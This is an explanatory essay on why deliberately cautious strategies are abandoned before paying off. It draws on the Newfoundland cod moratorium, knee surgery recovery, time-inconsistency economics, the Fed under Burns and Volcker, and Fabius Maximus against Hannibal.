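# Why deliberately cautious strategies are abandoned before they pay off

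## What a cautious strategy is and why dropping it needs explaining

A cautious strategy is a deliberate choice to hold back, accepting ongoing losses now for an expected gain later. A government may close a fishery so that the fish can breed, or a general may decline battle while waiting for reinforcements. Governments, companies and armies often drop such strategies after bearing much of the loss but before seeing the gain. Economists and political scientists have several explanations. The question now matters for artificial intelligence, where some developers have promised to pause under stated conditions and some critics want the whole field to slow down.

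Recovery from knee surgery is an everyday example. After an operation to rebuild the anterior cruciate ligament, which steadies the knee, a footballer may feel ready to play long before the graft finishes maturing, which can take one to two years. Waiting means missing matches and losing fitness in return for a lower chance of tearing the ligament again. *The Current State of Anterior Cruciate Ligament Reconstruction* reports that, in one group of patients, each extra month of waiting, up to nine months, was associated with about 51% less risk of reinjury. The true benefit could be smaller, because patients who wait may differ from those who return early, and a meta-analysis cited in the same review found no link between early return and second injuries among professionals.

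Canada's northern cod fishery is a public example on a much larger scale. On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed it for two years under a moratorium, a declared halt to an activity for a fixed time or until some condition holds. *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (Government of Canada, 1992) explains the reasoning. Cod spawn from about the age of seven, few fish of that age remained, and five- and six-year-olds would have made up 80% of any further catch. Two years without fishing would let these younger fish grow up and breed, and inshore boats could go out again in the spring of 1994. About 30,000 people immediately lost their jobs, as *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) recounts, and the government began by paying those without other support $225 a week.

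An exit criterion is the condition, written in advance, that ends a moratorium or pause. Crosbie gave a date and, more loosely, a condition that the spawning biomass (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) should return to its long-term average. His scientific advisers had made no catch projections beyond 1992, because they could not tell whether the unusually high death rate among cod would persist. According to a chronology by the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, the federal minister made the closure indefinite in January 1994, when the cod had still not recovered, and a $1.9 billion aid programme followed in May. Sports doctors face the same choice between a date and a condition. *Return‐to‐play timing and secondary anterior cruciate ligament injury risk* notes that their guidelines increasingly combine a minimum wait with a set of functional tests.

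Abandonment means dropping a cautious strategy before the date or condition at which its planners expected it to pay off. Northern cod is a small example. In 1998 the government reopened the inshore fishery, allowing boats to take 4,000 tonnes, when the offshore spawning stock, historically most of the total, was at 1–2% of its 1980s level. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A Strategy for the Recovery and Management of Cod Stocks* (2005) reports that the spawning stock in the central inshore area grew during the closure to a peak in 1998, shrank while the fishery was open, and began growing again after a second closure in 2003. Two years after that closure, it was still well below the peak. Other conditions in the water were also changing, but the timing is consistent with a reopening that came too soon.

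People who foresee that they will be tempted to stop can try to prevent it with a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes or prevents a later change of course. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, place these devices on a spectrum from hard to soft. A savings account that forfeits its interest if the saver misses a deposit is hard, while an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", where a lapse brings only some embarrassment, is soft. They reserve the term for arrangements people make to control their own behaviour and exclude those meant to influence others. That is too narrow for governments and companies, since a government that binds itself usually wants others to notice. The cod moratorium had little binding force, since a minister could end it by announcement, as one did in 2024.

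### Why restraint that was worth starting becomes more worth continuing

Suppose a cautious strategy loses 10 a year for five years and gains 80 at the end. Without discounting, losses and gains count the same whenever they occur, so the strategy is worth 80 − 50 = 30 at the start, and a sensible planner adopts it.

Three years later the planner has paid 30 and received nothing. Finishing would cost another 20 over two years and bring in 80, so carrying on is worth 60, twice what the whole strategy was worth on the first day. The 30 already paid is left out of the sum because it is gone either way. A planner who stops now ends up 30 down, while one who finishes ends up 30 ahead, a difference of 60.

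| Years completed | Balance so far | Cost still to come | Value of carrying on | Lowest chance of the 80 that justifies carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| 1 | −10 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |
| 3 | −30 | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | −40 | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |

Each year the balance falls by that year's cost, and the value of continuing rises by the same amount. More generally, if the final gain is V, the yearly cost is c and the full length is T years, the strategy is worth starting when V is greater than cT. After t years it is worth continuing when V is greater than c(T − t), which is easier to satisfy. A constant discount rate would make the figures smaller but keep the pattern, because each year that passes still brings the gain nearer and leaves fewer yearly costs to cover.

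Quitting also becomes steadily harder to justify. On the first day, a yearly cost above 16 would have justified abandoning the plan. After three years, the remaining yearly cost would have to exceed 40.

This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the whole gain comes at the end. The reasoning changes when the gain comes gradually, as it does for the knee patient. If every month of waiting halves the remaining risk, the first month removes about half of the original risk, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth. Each month away from play is about as great a sacrifice as the last but reduces the risk by less, so at some point it makes sense to go back and play.

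The other assumption is that the end gets closer as the planner waits. If the planner learned after three years that the gain of 80 would arrive more than six years late, with the cost still at 10 a year, the remaining cost would exceed the gain and stopping would be right. Newfoundland's fishing communities faced a far longer delay when a closure planned for two years lasted 32.

### Five things that can change

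Abandoning a strategy that was never worthwhile needs no theory to explain it. But if the benefits of restraint outweighed its drawbacks at the start, and do so by more each year, then a decision-maker who stops must be weighing them differently. There are five main possible explanations for what changed.

1. Preferences or incentives shift over time, so that the planner no longer wants the plan when the bill arrives, for example through present bias, the extra weight people give to costs that fall right now. The telling evidence would be a reversal by the same person on the same information, above all if that person saw it coming and would have paid beforehand to prevent it.
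2. Decision-makers face judgement before the results arrive: a minister who takes over after year three and leaves after year four answers for another 10 of cost and gets no credit for the 80. If this is the cause, endings should bunch around elections and changes of leadership, and leaders with secure tenure should hold out longer on the same facts.
3. Organised groups bear the costs, and an industry that pays 8 of the yearly 10 but will receive only 5 of the final 80 stands to lose 11 after year three by letting the restraint run on, even though the country as a whole gains 60. Look for lobbying by those who pay, and for restraint that lasts longer where the government compensates them.
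4. Rivals press ahead, and whoever holds back then watches a competitor take the 80 or destroy it. The ending should follow a rival's move or a well-founded fear of one, and the same decision-maker should be willing to carry on if the rival verifiably stops.
5. The facts change, and the caution turns out to cost more or promise less than the planners believed. In that case people with no stake in the matter should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and the evidence should be older than the decision to stop.

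Several of these can operate at once, and they overlap. A rival's advance, for example, is itself a new fact. But an agreement with the rival could bring the 80 back, which no agreement could do if the gain had never been there.

### Telling a sound strategy from a failing one

The fifth explanation needs the most care, because it is the one under which stopping is correct. Take the same example after year three, but suppose that the 80 has become uncertain. Carrying on costs 20 and brings 80 multiplied by the chance of success, so it pays only if that chance is above one quarter. At 30% the planner gains 4 on average by continuing. At 20% the planner loses 4 and should stop. (There is an exception. If a fourth year would reveal for certain whether the 80 is coming, then even at 20% it is worth paying for that year: the cost is 10, and one time in five the planner goes on to spend another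 10 and collect 80, which leaves an average gain of 4.)

An auditor who looked only at the accounts could not tell these situations apart, because all of them show 30 spent and nothing earned. In *Vulnerabilities of Middles*, the management scholar Rosabeth Moss Kanter (2021) writes, "Everything can look like a failure in the middle." But a real failure looks the same, and its defenders can truthfully say that the gains were never due until the end.

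Watching people change their minds does not settle the question either. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, and only about 20% still chose it when the day came. Many economists read this as impatience. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that perfectly consistent people could change their choices in the same way. For example, people might prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of enjoyment on four days out of five, and on the fifth feel so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5. A week ahead, they do not know which kind of day it will be, so they choose the healthy snack, which is better by 0.2 units on average. When the day comes, 80% of them will want the unhealthy one.

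Strack and Taubinsky also give a stylised example in which a person plans to split a task evenly between two dates but, on the first date, does 45% of it on average. Economists summarise impatience here with a number, β, the weight a person gives to later effort relative to immediate effort. A value of 1 means no bias, and lower values mean more impatience. Depending on what the person learned between planning and acting, and on how steeply the work gets harder, the same behaviour fits values of β from 0.15, extreme impatience, to 8.17, an equally extreme preference for getting the work done now. When people choose along a single scale and have one favourite point on it, researchers can rule out a consistent planner only if the later ranking of two options always reverses the earlier one, whatever the person has learned. They rarely see that pattern. The published version, Strack and Taubinsky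 (2026), proposes asking people to value their options in terms of something whose worth to them doesn't change, such as money far in the future.

Anyone considering a binding commitment has to ask whether they know more now than they will later. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner who, before a ten-mile training session, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The contract will keep her running if the threat of losing $1,000 outweighs her reluctance on the road. Whether it benefits her depends on how accurately she judged the run's drawbacks and benefits before she set off. She may have forgotten how much running hurts, and she has newer information once she is on the road. Likewise, a government three years into a moratorium knows things that its predecessor did not.

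The evidence on why the cod moratorium ended in June 2024 can support more than one explanation. The fisheries minister, Diane Lebouthillier, reopened the commercial fishery with a Canadian quota of 18,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The Government of Canada announces the historic return* (2024) argues that the stock had been in the "cautious" zone since 2016 and that Canada allows commercial fishing of comparable stocks in that zone. This argument seems to reflect a change in the facts, but the stock had moved out of the "critical" zone because government scientists revised their model and lowered the threshold, using better data on young cod and on capelin, the small fish that cod eat. The fisheries scientist George Rose told The Independent, for *DFO ‘rolling the dice’ with cod fishery announcement, says scientist*, that the criteria had changed but the stock had not.

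The minister's officials had the new assessment and still advised against reopening. FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024) reports that they recommended keeping the existing small-scale fishery at 13,000 tonnes and warned that the 18,000-tonne option could push the stock back towards the critical zone. FFAW-Unifor, the inshore fishers' union, was suing the government at the time, so it had reasons to present the documents this way. However, National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* describes a briefing note in which political advisers argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". The offshore fleet, which the moratorium had shut out, also wanted to return. On this evidence, how politicians expected to be judged and pressure from an organised group explain the date of the reopening better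 than the biology does.

The cod have since come back. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 in 2024, and in the "healthy" zone. In June the government raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes, according to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026). The assessors add that repeatedly lowering the thresholds has made the stock look better than its weight alone would justify, though the recent growth in weight is real. Capelin are also more plentiful than at almost any time since their collapse in 1991, and the marine scientist Tyler Eddy, whom Forward interviewed, estimates that boats still take only 5–7% of the cod each year.

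The neighbouring stock off southern Newfoundland fared worse. The government reopened that fishery in 1997, after the fish had recovered enough to support a small commercial catch, and tripled the quota within two years before cutting it back. In November 2026 government scientists said the stock was at some of its lowest levels ever, as Fagan (2026) reports in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*. Warmer water and past catches may both have contributed. Judged by results alone, the reopening that officials advised against looks wise and the one that followed a measured recovery looks rash. This is a good reason to judge such decisions by what people knew at the time.

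## Plans that look best in advance and worse when the cost arrives

People sometimes drop a plan without having learned anything new. A smoker decides on Monday to quit on Friday, then on Friday decides to quit next week. A government announces that it will never pay a ransom, then pays once kidnappers hold its citizens. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best when the planner made it is no longer what the planner wants when it is time to carry it out.

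The smoker gives in out of impatience, but the government may be patient and still have a reason to abandon its plan. It ruled out ransoms in advance to discourage kidnappers, but after a kidnapping, refusing to pay can no longer prevent that crime, while paying would bring the hostages home. Either impatience or this change in incentives can lead to a cautious strategy being abandoned, but a cure for impatience may do nothing for a patient government if nobody believes it will refuse to pay.

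### Impatience

Robert Strotz (1955) concluded in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that people who are free to reconsider a plan generally won't keep to it, even if everything turns out as they expected. Whether they do depends on how the weight they give to future outcomes falls with delay. If every extra year of delay lowers the weight by the same proportion, a plan made in 1956 survives, because the planner compares 1957 with 1958 in the same way in 1956 as in 1957. Under any other pattern, the comparison shifts as the dates come closer, and the planner wants to revise the plan.

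The usual way of writing this down comes from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak about how much one generation cares for the next. In 1997 David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the conflict between a person's present and later selves:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's enjoyment or pain, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. Delta (δ) is ordinary discounting, which takes off the same proportion for each further day. Beta (β) is the measure of impatience that Strack and Taubinsky found hard to determine, and it applies once to every day after today. If β is 1, the person discounts at a constant rate and sticks to plans. If β is below 1, the person gives the later of two neighbouring days δ times the weight of the earlier one while both are in the future, but only βδ times once the earlier day arrives.

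A person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 cares equally about all future days but half as much about any of them as about today. Suppose a task has a cost of 6 on the day she does it and brings a gain of 10 the day after. In advance, both the cost and the gain lie in the future, so the task is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2 and she plans to do it. On the day, the cost counts in full and the task is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she doesn't do it. She would also reverse herself for any other gain between 6 and 12.

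This explains well why people fail to begin, but less well why they stop halfway. With the same β, the planner who pays 10 a year for five years to gain 80 counts this year's cost in full and everything later at half. On the first day, the strategy is worth −10 + 0.5 × (80 − 40) = +10. After three years, carrying on is worth −10 + 0.5 × (80 − 10) = +25. So an impatient planner who pays the first year's cost should be willing to pay the rest, as long as the yearly cost stays level and the only alternative is to quit.

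Postponement is a greater danger than outright abandonment. Suppose the planner can take a year off after year three and then finish. The break moves both remaining payments into the future, so it is worth 0.5 × (80 − 20) = +30, compared with 25 for continuing immediately. A year later the planner faces the same figures and makes the same choice. The planner would take the break even if it reduced the final gain by anything up to 10, whereas someone with β = 1 would never accept a break that reduced the gain at all. An impatient government is therefore more likely to suspend a measure than to repeal it, and may keep suspending it while sincerely intending to resume.

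A planner who foresaw this would realise that the break might never end, and that the choice would then be between 25 and nothing. Economists differ over how much foresight to assume. Laibson's consumers foresee their own reversals, while George Akerlof, who had used the same weights in 1991 with δ set to 1, assumed that people do not. Strotz thought that someone who recognises the problem could either bind herself in advance or choose the best plan that she will actually follow. He bound himself by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used.

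Laibson sees signs of such foresight in what households own. At the end of 1994, Americans held $28.5 trillion of domestic assets, over two-thirds of it in forms that are hard to spend quickly, such as pensions, houses and land. This is weak evidence because people buy houses to live in and pensions for the tax relief, as Laibson partly acknowledges.

Laboratory evidence is more direct, though the stakes are small. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers split 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, and compared the choices they made two days ahead with those made when the work was imminent. He found far more present bias when the consequence was certain as well as immediate, as the sacrifices in a cautious strategy usually are. But a strong pull towards the present does not always make people reverse their plans. Ericson and Laibson (2018) point out that some people who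 favour present enjoyment have consistent preferences and do not want to bind themselves.

### How consistent people can form an inconsistent group

A theory about one person's weakness may not apply to a cabinet or a parliament, whose members differ in patience. But Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, show that a group that adds up its members' interests will behave as if it were present-biased whenever they differ in patience, even if each member is perfectly consistent.

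Suppose two people share whatever the group receives. One gives each later year half the weight of the year before, and the other gives it nine-tenths.

| Years from now | Impatient member's weight | Patient member's weight | Group average | Return the group requires to wait one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 24% |
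| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 19% |

If the group is offered 100 now or 135 in a year, it takes the 100, because it values the later 135 at only 135 × 0.7 = 94.5. If it plans a year ahead, choosing between 100 in one year and 135 in two, it prefers to wait, because it values the 135 at 135 × 0.53 = 71.55 and the 100 at 100 × 0.7 = 70. When the year has passed, the choice is again between 100 now and 135 in a year, so the group takes the 100.

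The impatient member always wanted the 100 and the patient member always wanted the 135, but how much each has at stake depends on how far away the choice is. If the choice is immediate, waiting is a loss of 32.5 for the impatient member and a gain of 21.5 for the patient one. A year ahead, the impatient member's loss is halved to 16.25, while the patient member's gain falls only to 19.35. Patient members therefore tend to win arguments about the distant future but lose when the choice is immediate.

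In a larger population with discount factors spread evenly from 0 to 1, the group's weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They follow a hyperbola, the curve that psychologists had already fitted to the behaviour of impatient individuals. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) extends the result beyond simple addition. It shows that if members differ in patience, any formula for combining their preferences must let one person dictate, sometimes contradict a unanimous preference, or be inconsistent.

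A group is consistent, in the sense used here, if it ranks two options the same way however far off they are. A group can fail that test and still stick to its plans. The pair above reverses its choice because it resets both members to equal weight each year. If next year it instead kept the weights behind its original plan, 0.5 for the impatient member and 0.9 for the patient one, it would compare a loss of 32.5 × 0.5 = 16.25 with a gain of 21.5 × 0.9 = 19.35, and it would wait as planned. After five years, however, the patient member would count for about nineteen times as much as the impatient one. Few groups would accept that, and a parliament that gives every member one vote each year doesn't work that way.

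A group can also vote to abandon a cautious plan even if no voter's preferences change. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters: one cares only about the first year, one halves the weight of each further year, and one weighs all years equally. In a version with round numbers, they choose among three three-year plans: a steady plan of 10, 10, 10; a sacrifice of 11, 4, 16, which gives up most of the middle year for a large gain in the last; and a diluted sacrifice of 12, 4, 13. The first and third voters prefer the sacrifice to the steady plan. The first and second prefer the diluted version to the full sacrifice. But the second and third prefer the steady plan to the diluted version. The group could therefore adopt the sacrifice, weaken it and abandon it in three votes on the same afternoon.

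To see how real people choose for others, Jackson and Yariv ran an experiment with 60 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), a draft of the later articles, describes it in detail. Each participant made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three, and the researchers then paid another participant as one of the three. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for three dates, so nobody had to wait. The researchers gave each group member an exchange rate that imitated patience. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 and a grey one 0.81. Most participants saw only the resulting payments. Others, in separate sessions, saw the tokens and chose in much the same way.

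In one pair of choices, participants chose between payments to a group of three. Two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 regardless. An early payment would give the first two 105 each, and a larger, later one would give them 32 and 144. When both payments were delayed by one period, the earlier one would give them 21 and 95, and the later one 6 and 130. More than a third of participants chose the earlier payment in the first case and the later one in the second. Across all such pairs, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one of the 60 was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the group's total, and the rest also disliked inequality.

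The numbers are striking, but they follow largely from arithmetic. The early payment gives the two members a larger total in the first case (210 against 176) and a smaller one in the second (116 against 136), so anyone who tries to do the most good overall will count as present-biased. The participants felt no temptation and never went back on an earlier decision. They added up other people's interests in the way the theorem requires, which is a reason to think that it describes well-meaning officials. The experiment did not test whether actual committees drop their plans for this reason.

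### Promises that matter only until others have acted

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) describe a policymaker who has a fixed goal that everyone shares, knows how the economy works and takes the whole future into account. The best plan still fails, for a reason they say is "not due to myopia". People act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, so the government would like to promise the policy that leads them to act well today. Once they have acted, a government that picks the best policy available has no reason to consider how expectations of that policy shaped their behaviour, because it can no longer change what they did.

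One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that living there is worth 10 more to the owners than living elsewhere, that levees cost 30, and that a flood without levees would do 50 of damage. The country is best off if nobody builds there. If people build and the government protects them, the country ends up 20 worse off. The government therefore announces that it will build no levees. But once the houses are standing, it makes sense to spend 30 to save 50. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. By the same logic, a government should cancel every patent as soon as the invention exists, but nobody proposes this because inventors would stop inventing.

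The problem arises only when the people affected by a plan can anticipate what the planner will do later. Kydland and Prescott contrast it with planning against nature, where taking the best step at each point does produce the best plan. Expectations about when a fishing moratorium will end do not affect how cod breed, but boat owners who expect it to end early might keep their boats, and a large idle fleet would make the moratorium harder to maintain.

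Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put numbers to the case of inflation. Inflation is harmful, and increasingly so as it rises, but inflation that takes people by surprise has benefits. It can reduce unemployment for a time, and it shrinks the real value of government debt. On the $1 trillion that the US government owed in 1981, one surprise percentage point was worth about $10 billion. With convenient values for the two effects, the loss in any year is

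loss = π²/2 − 4(π − πᵉ)

where π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The central bank chooses π after people have formed their expectations. Each further point of inflation then adds π to the loss and takes away 4, so the bank keeps going until inflation reaches 4, whatever people expected.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the central bank delivers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
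| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

People who understand the bank's position expect 4 and get 4, so there is no surprise and no benefit, and the loss is 8. If the bank could bind itself to zero and people believed it, the loss would be 0. This would be a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be hard. If people trust a bank that is not bound in this way, it can do better still by breaking its word, for a loss of −8.

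The last row describes a central bank that begins to restrain inflation before anyone believes it will persist. Employers and unions have set wages expecting 4% inflation, so when prices stop rising, the surprise raises unemployment. The bank loses 16 by holding firm and 8 by giving in. This never happens in Barro and Gordon's basic model, because people foresee policy exactly. But if the public takes three years to be convinced, holding firm loses 48 in that time and giving in loses 24. From the fourth year the firm bank loses nothing while the other still loses 8 a year, so their total losses are equal at the end of the sixth. A patient bank should hold firm, provided that it is right about the three years. Public doubt about its resolve increases the losses from restraint, and each retreat gives the public a reason to doubt for longer next time.

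Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. Barro and Gordon suppose that if the bank breaks its promise, people expect 4% inflation the following year and then trust it again. Cheating on a promise of zero inflation gains the bank 8 now and loses it 8 a year later. If the bank discounts next year at all, it gains by cheating, so nobody believes the promise. It can still credibly promise inflation of 4 × (1 − q)/(1 + q) percent, where q is the weight it gives to next year. That is about 0.2% when q is 0.9 and about 1.3% when q is 0.5. Impatience therefore makes the problem worse, although it did not create it. A longer punishment would make stricter promises believable. A known final year would stop reputation from working, because the bank would lose nothing later by cheating in that year.

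They also consider a central bank for which the benefit per point of surprise inflation, instead of staying at 4, switches unpredictably between 2 in calm years and 6 in emergencies. If the bank could commit to a rule, the best one would be 2% deflation in calm years and 2% inflation in emergencies. These average out to zero, so people expect zero. The bank loses 6 in each calm year and gains 10 in each emergency, leaving it 2 ahead on average. In a calm year, the deflation looks like pointless austerity, and a bank free to choose would abandon it at once. But it keeps the public expecting low inflation, so that inflation in the next emergency still comes as a surprise.

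One way to tell the two kinds of inconsistency apart is to ask whether a secret arrangement would help. It could help the smoker, but not a central bank, whose problem is what other people expect.

### US inflation from Burns to Volcker

Economists often illustrate the theory with the United States in the 1970s. When Arthur Burns became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in February 1970, consumer prices were rising by about 6% a year. Over the next decade the Fed repeatedly tightened policy to slow inflation, then eased when unemployment rose. Between early 1972 and July 1974 it raised the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge one another for overnight loans, from below 4% to about 13%. A deep recession followed, and by May 1975 the rate was near 5%, although prices were still rising by more than 9% a year. Inflation fell to about 5% at the end of 1976, but climbed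 to 9% by the end of 1978 and above 13% a year later.

Paul Volcker became Fed chairman in August 1979. On 6 October he announced that the Fed would control the growth of bank reserves, and through them the money supply, and would let interest rates move much more freely. Volcker later explained that he wanted to persuade the public and also to discipline the Fed, which would find it hard to back off from announced money targets even if interest rates became painful. His explanation points to time inconsistency, since he expected the temptation to back off and tried to block it beforehand.

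The federal funds rate passed 17% in April 1980. By July it had fallen to about 9%, well below inflation, which was still around 13%. Anyone watching interest rates could reasonably have concluded that the Fed had given up again at the first sign of recession. By December the rate was back near 19%. A second, longer recession began in July 1981. Unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, by which time inflation was below 4%.

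The Fed's easing in 1980 resulted partly from following the October rule, which Volcker had hoped would prevent such a retreat. In March President Carter imposed controls on consumer credit, households abruptly cut their borrowing and spending, and the money supply shrank. Banks then needed fewer reserves, and because the Fed was targeting reserves, interest rates fell steeply. The Fed could have overridden the rule and kept rates high, and its critics thought it should have. But the Fed was following its published procedure during a sudden slump, so the easing was not simply a loss of patience.

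Whatever the motive, the public saw another reversal. In the table's terms, people had new reason to keep expecting inflation of 4 while the central bank tried to deliver 0. That may have made the second recession worse, although the much higher interest rates of 1981 would have hurt anyway. IMF economists have since found premature easing in many inflation episodes in other countries.

### Weak resolve or a misread economy

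Barro and Gordon thought their model fitted the period. In the model, when the natural rate of unemployment (the rate an economy settles at when inflation holds no surprises) goes up, surprise inflation becomes more attractive to policymakers, and the inflation people expect rises too. They noted that the natural rate and expected inflation had both risen in the United States over the previous 10 to 15 years.

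The economist Athanasios Orphanides starts from the same deterioration but reaches a different conclusion, because he doubts that the Fed knew about it. Officials in the 1970s judged policy partly by the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Productivity growth had slowed, but few people had noticed, so estimates of what the economy could produce were far too high. The Fed therefore believed that factories and workers were idle when the economy had little slack.

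An error like this can have a large effect. Under a well-known formula that John Taylor published in 1993, the interest rate should equal 2%, plus inflation, plus half the excess of inflation over 2%, plus half the output gap. With inflation at 6% and no gap, the formula gives a rate of 10%. If officials wrongly believe that output is 8% below its potential, the formula gives 6%, which is no higher than inflation. Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, applied the formula to the data the US Commerce Department published at the time, and found that a central bank following it in the 1970s would have set policy much as the Fed did and made roughly the same mistakes.

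Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, also looked for signs that the Fed had become tougher by estimating how it responded to the information it had at the time between 1966 and 1995. The Fed reacted strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after Volcker's appointment. The earlier period differed because the Fed responded too strongly to shortfalls in output that later proved illusory. This contradicts the common view that the Fed under Burns saw inflation coming and responded weakly.

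Officials may also have misunderstood what causes inflation. Nelson (2004), in *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*, argues that both their statements and their actions fit the explanation that they did not regard it as a monetary problem. He rules out every other explanation except mistakes about the output gap. Hetzel (2025), in *Making Milton Friedman's Monetarism Relevant Again*, likewise describes the nonmonetary view as dominant within the Fed in the 1960s and early 1970s. Burns blamed much of the inflation on the power of unions and large firms to push up wages and prices, and he supported direct controls on both. On that view, high interest rates cause unemployment and do little about prices, so cutting them in a recession gives up nothing of value.

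Burns himself gave the best evidence against this reading. In a September 1979 lecture called "The Anguish of Central Banking", he said that the Fed could have ended the inflation at any point in the previous fifteen years, but had not because it was caught up in the political and philosophical currents of the time. White House tapes also record President Nixon pressing him to keep money easy before the 1972 election. But Burns was explaining a failure after the fact, and may have found it easier to blame the times than his own understanding of economics.

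Orphanides's statistical argument also has a gap. He takes the Fed's forecasts and estimates as given and asks whether it responded sensibly to them. If officials' fear of a recession made them too ready to believe that the economy had idle capacity or that inflation would soon fall, they would pass his test even though that fear had influenced policy. Such wishful thinking is hard to rule out because the errors ran in the same direction for years. But private forecasters and academic economists, who had no interest rates to set, made similar errors about productivity, which makes an honest mistake more likely.

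Misjudgement is the better explanation for most of the 1970s, though political pressure made it worse. The years after 1979 fit the theory of time inconsistency more closely, because Volcker's Fed believed it could stop inflation, expected to be tempted to relent and faced a public that doubted it. But it kept policy tight through 1981 and into the summer of 1982, as unemployment approached 10%, and eased only when inflation had fallen to about 7%. The Fed had no more legal independence than it had under Burns, which complicates the case for central bank independence as a remedy. In the model, the temptation to inflate is the same every year, so the model alone cannot explain why Volcker resisted it.

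## Leaders who are judged before the results are in

Volcker's critics could not dismiss him during the recession of 1981–82. A Fed chairman serves a four-year term, and a president who dislikes his policy can do little but wait for the term to end. Most people who carry out a cautious strategy have much less protection. Voters, clients or a head of government can remove them, and usually have to decide whether to do so before the strategy has produced results.

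Judging a leader before the results are in creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent who knows more about the work, and cannot directly observe the agent's effort or skill. When the agent is cautious, the principal sees burnt farms, lost sales or unemployment, but not the disaster that the agent prevented. The losses look the same as those produced by an incompetent agent who prevented nothing.

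Suppose voters think a new leader is 70% likely to be competent, and that an incompetent leader would have a visibly bad year 90% of the time. Voters who understand that the strategy involves early losses might expect even a competent leader to have a bad year 80% of the time. After three bad years in a row, they should still think the leader is 62% likely to be competent. Voters who know nothing about the strategy might expect a competent leader to have a bad year only 30% of the time. For them, the same three years lower the estimate to 8%, and given their beliefs, they would be right to dismiss the leader. Neither group is impatient; they differ only in how well they understand the strategy, which a leader at war may be unable to explain without also revealing it to the enemy.

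### Fabius and Hannibal

The Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC and destroyed two Roman armies within about six months. After the second defeat, at Lake Trasimene in June 217, the Romans made Quintus Fabius Maximus dictator, an emergency office that gave one man supreme command for at most six months. Plutarch explains Fabius's reasoning in *Life of Fabius Maximus*, written about three centuries later. Rome had plenty of time, money and men. Hannibal had a small army of experienced soldiers and excellent cavalry, but no city or port in Italy from which to supply it. He could use his advantages only in battle, so Fabius refused to fight him. Fabius camped on hills where the cavalry could not reach him, moved when Hannibal moved, and stayed close enough to threaten anyone who strayed from Hannibal's army.

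Hannibal's weak point was foraging, and acoup.blog's *Fireside Friday, May 15, 2026* (2026) explains why this would have defeated any siege of Rome. With garrisons in the fortified towns nearby, the Romans could have picked off small foraging parties. A large party would have left too few men in the siege lines to resist an attack from inside the city.

An army that avoids battle cannot protect farms. Hannibal marched into Campania, some of the best land in Italy, and burned it while Fabius watched from the heights. Minucius, his deputy, joked that the dictator kept finding his men good seats for the spectacle. Fabius then trapped Hannibal in a valley there and blocked the way out with 4,000 men. Hannibal's men tied torches to the horns of about 2,000 cattle and drove them towards the passes at night. The guards thought they were surrounded and left their posts, and Hannibal's army marched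 out. The only visible results of Fabius's strategy so far were the damage to Campania and this embarrassing escape.

Hannibal also gave the Romans a reason to suspect Fabius of treachery. He burned the land around Fabius's estates but spared the estates and set guards over them. When the Senate refused to pay for 240 prisoners whom Fabius had agreed to ransom, Fabius sold the estates and paid the ransom himself. A tribune related to Minucius still called him a traitor.

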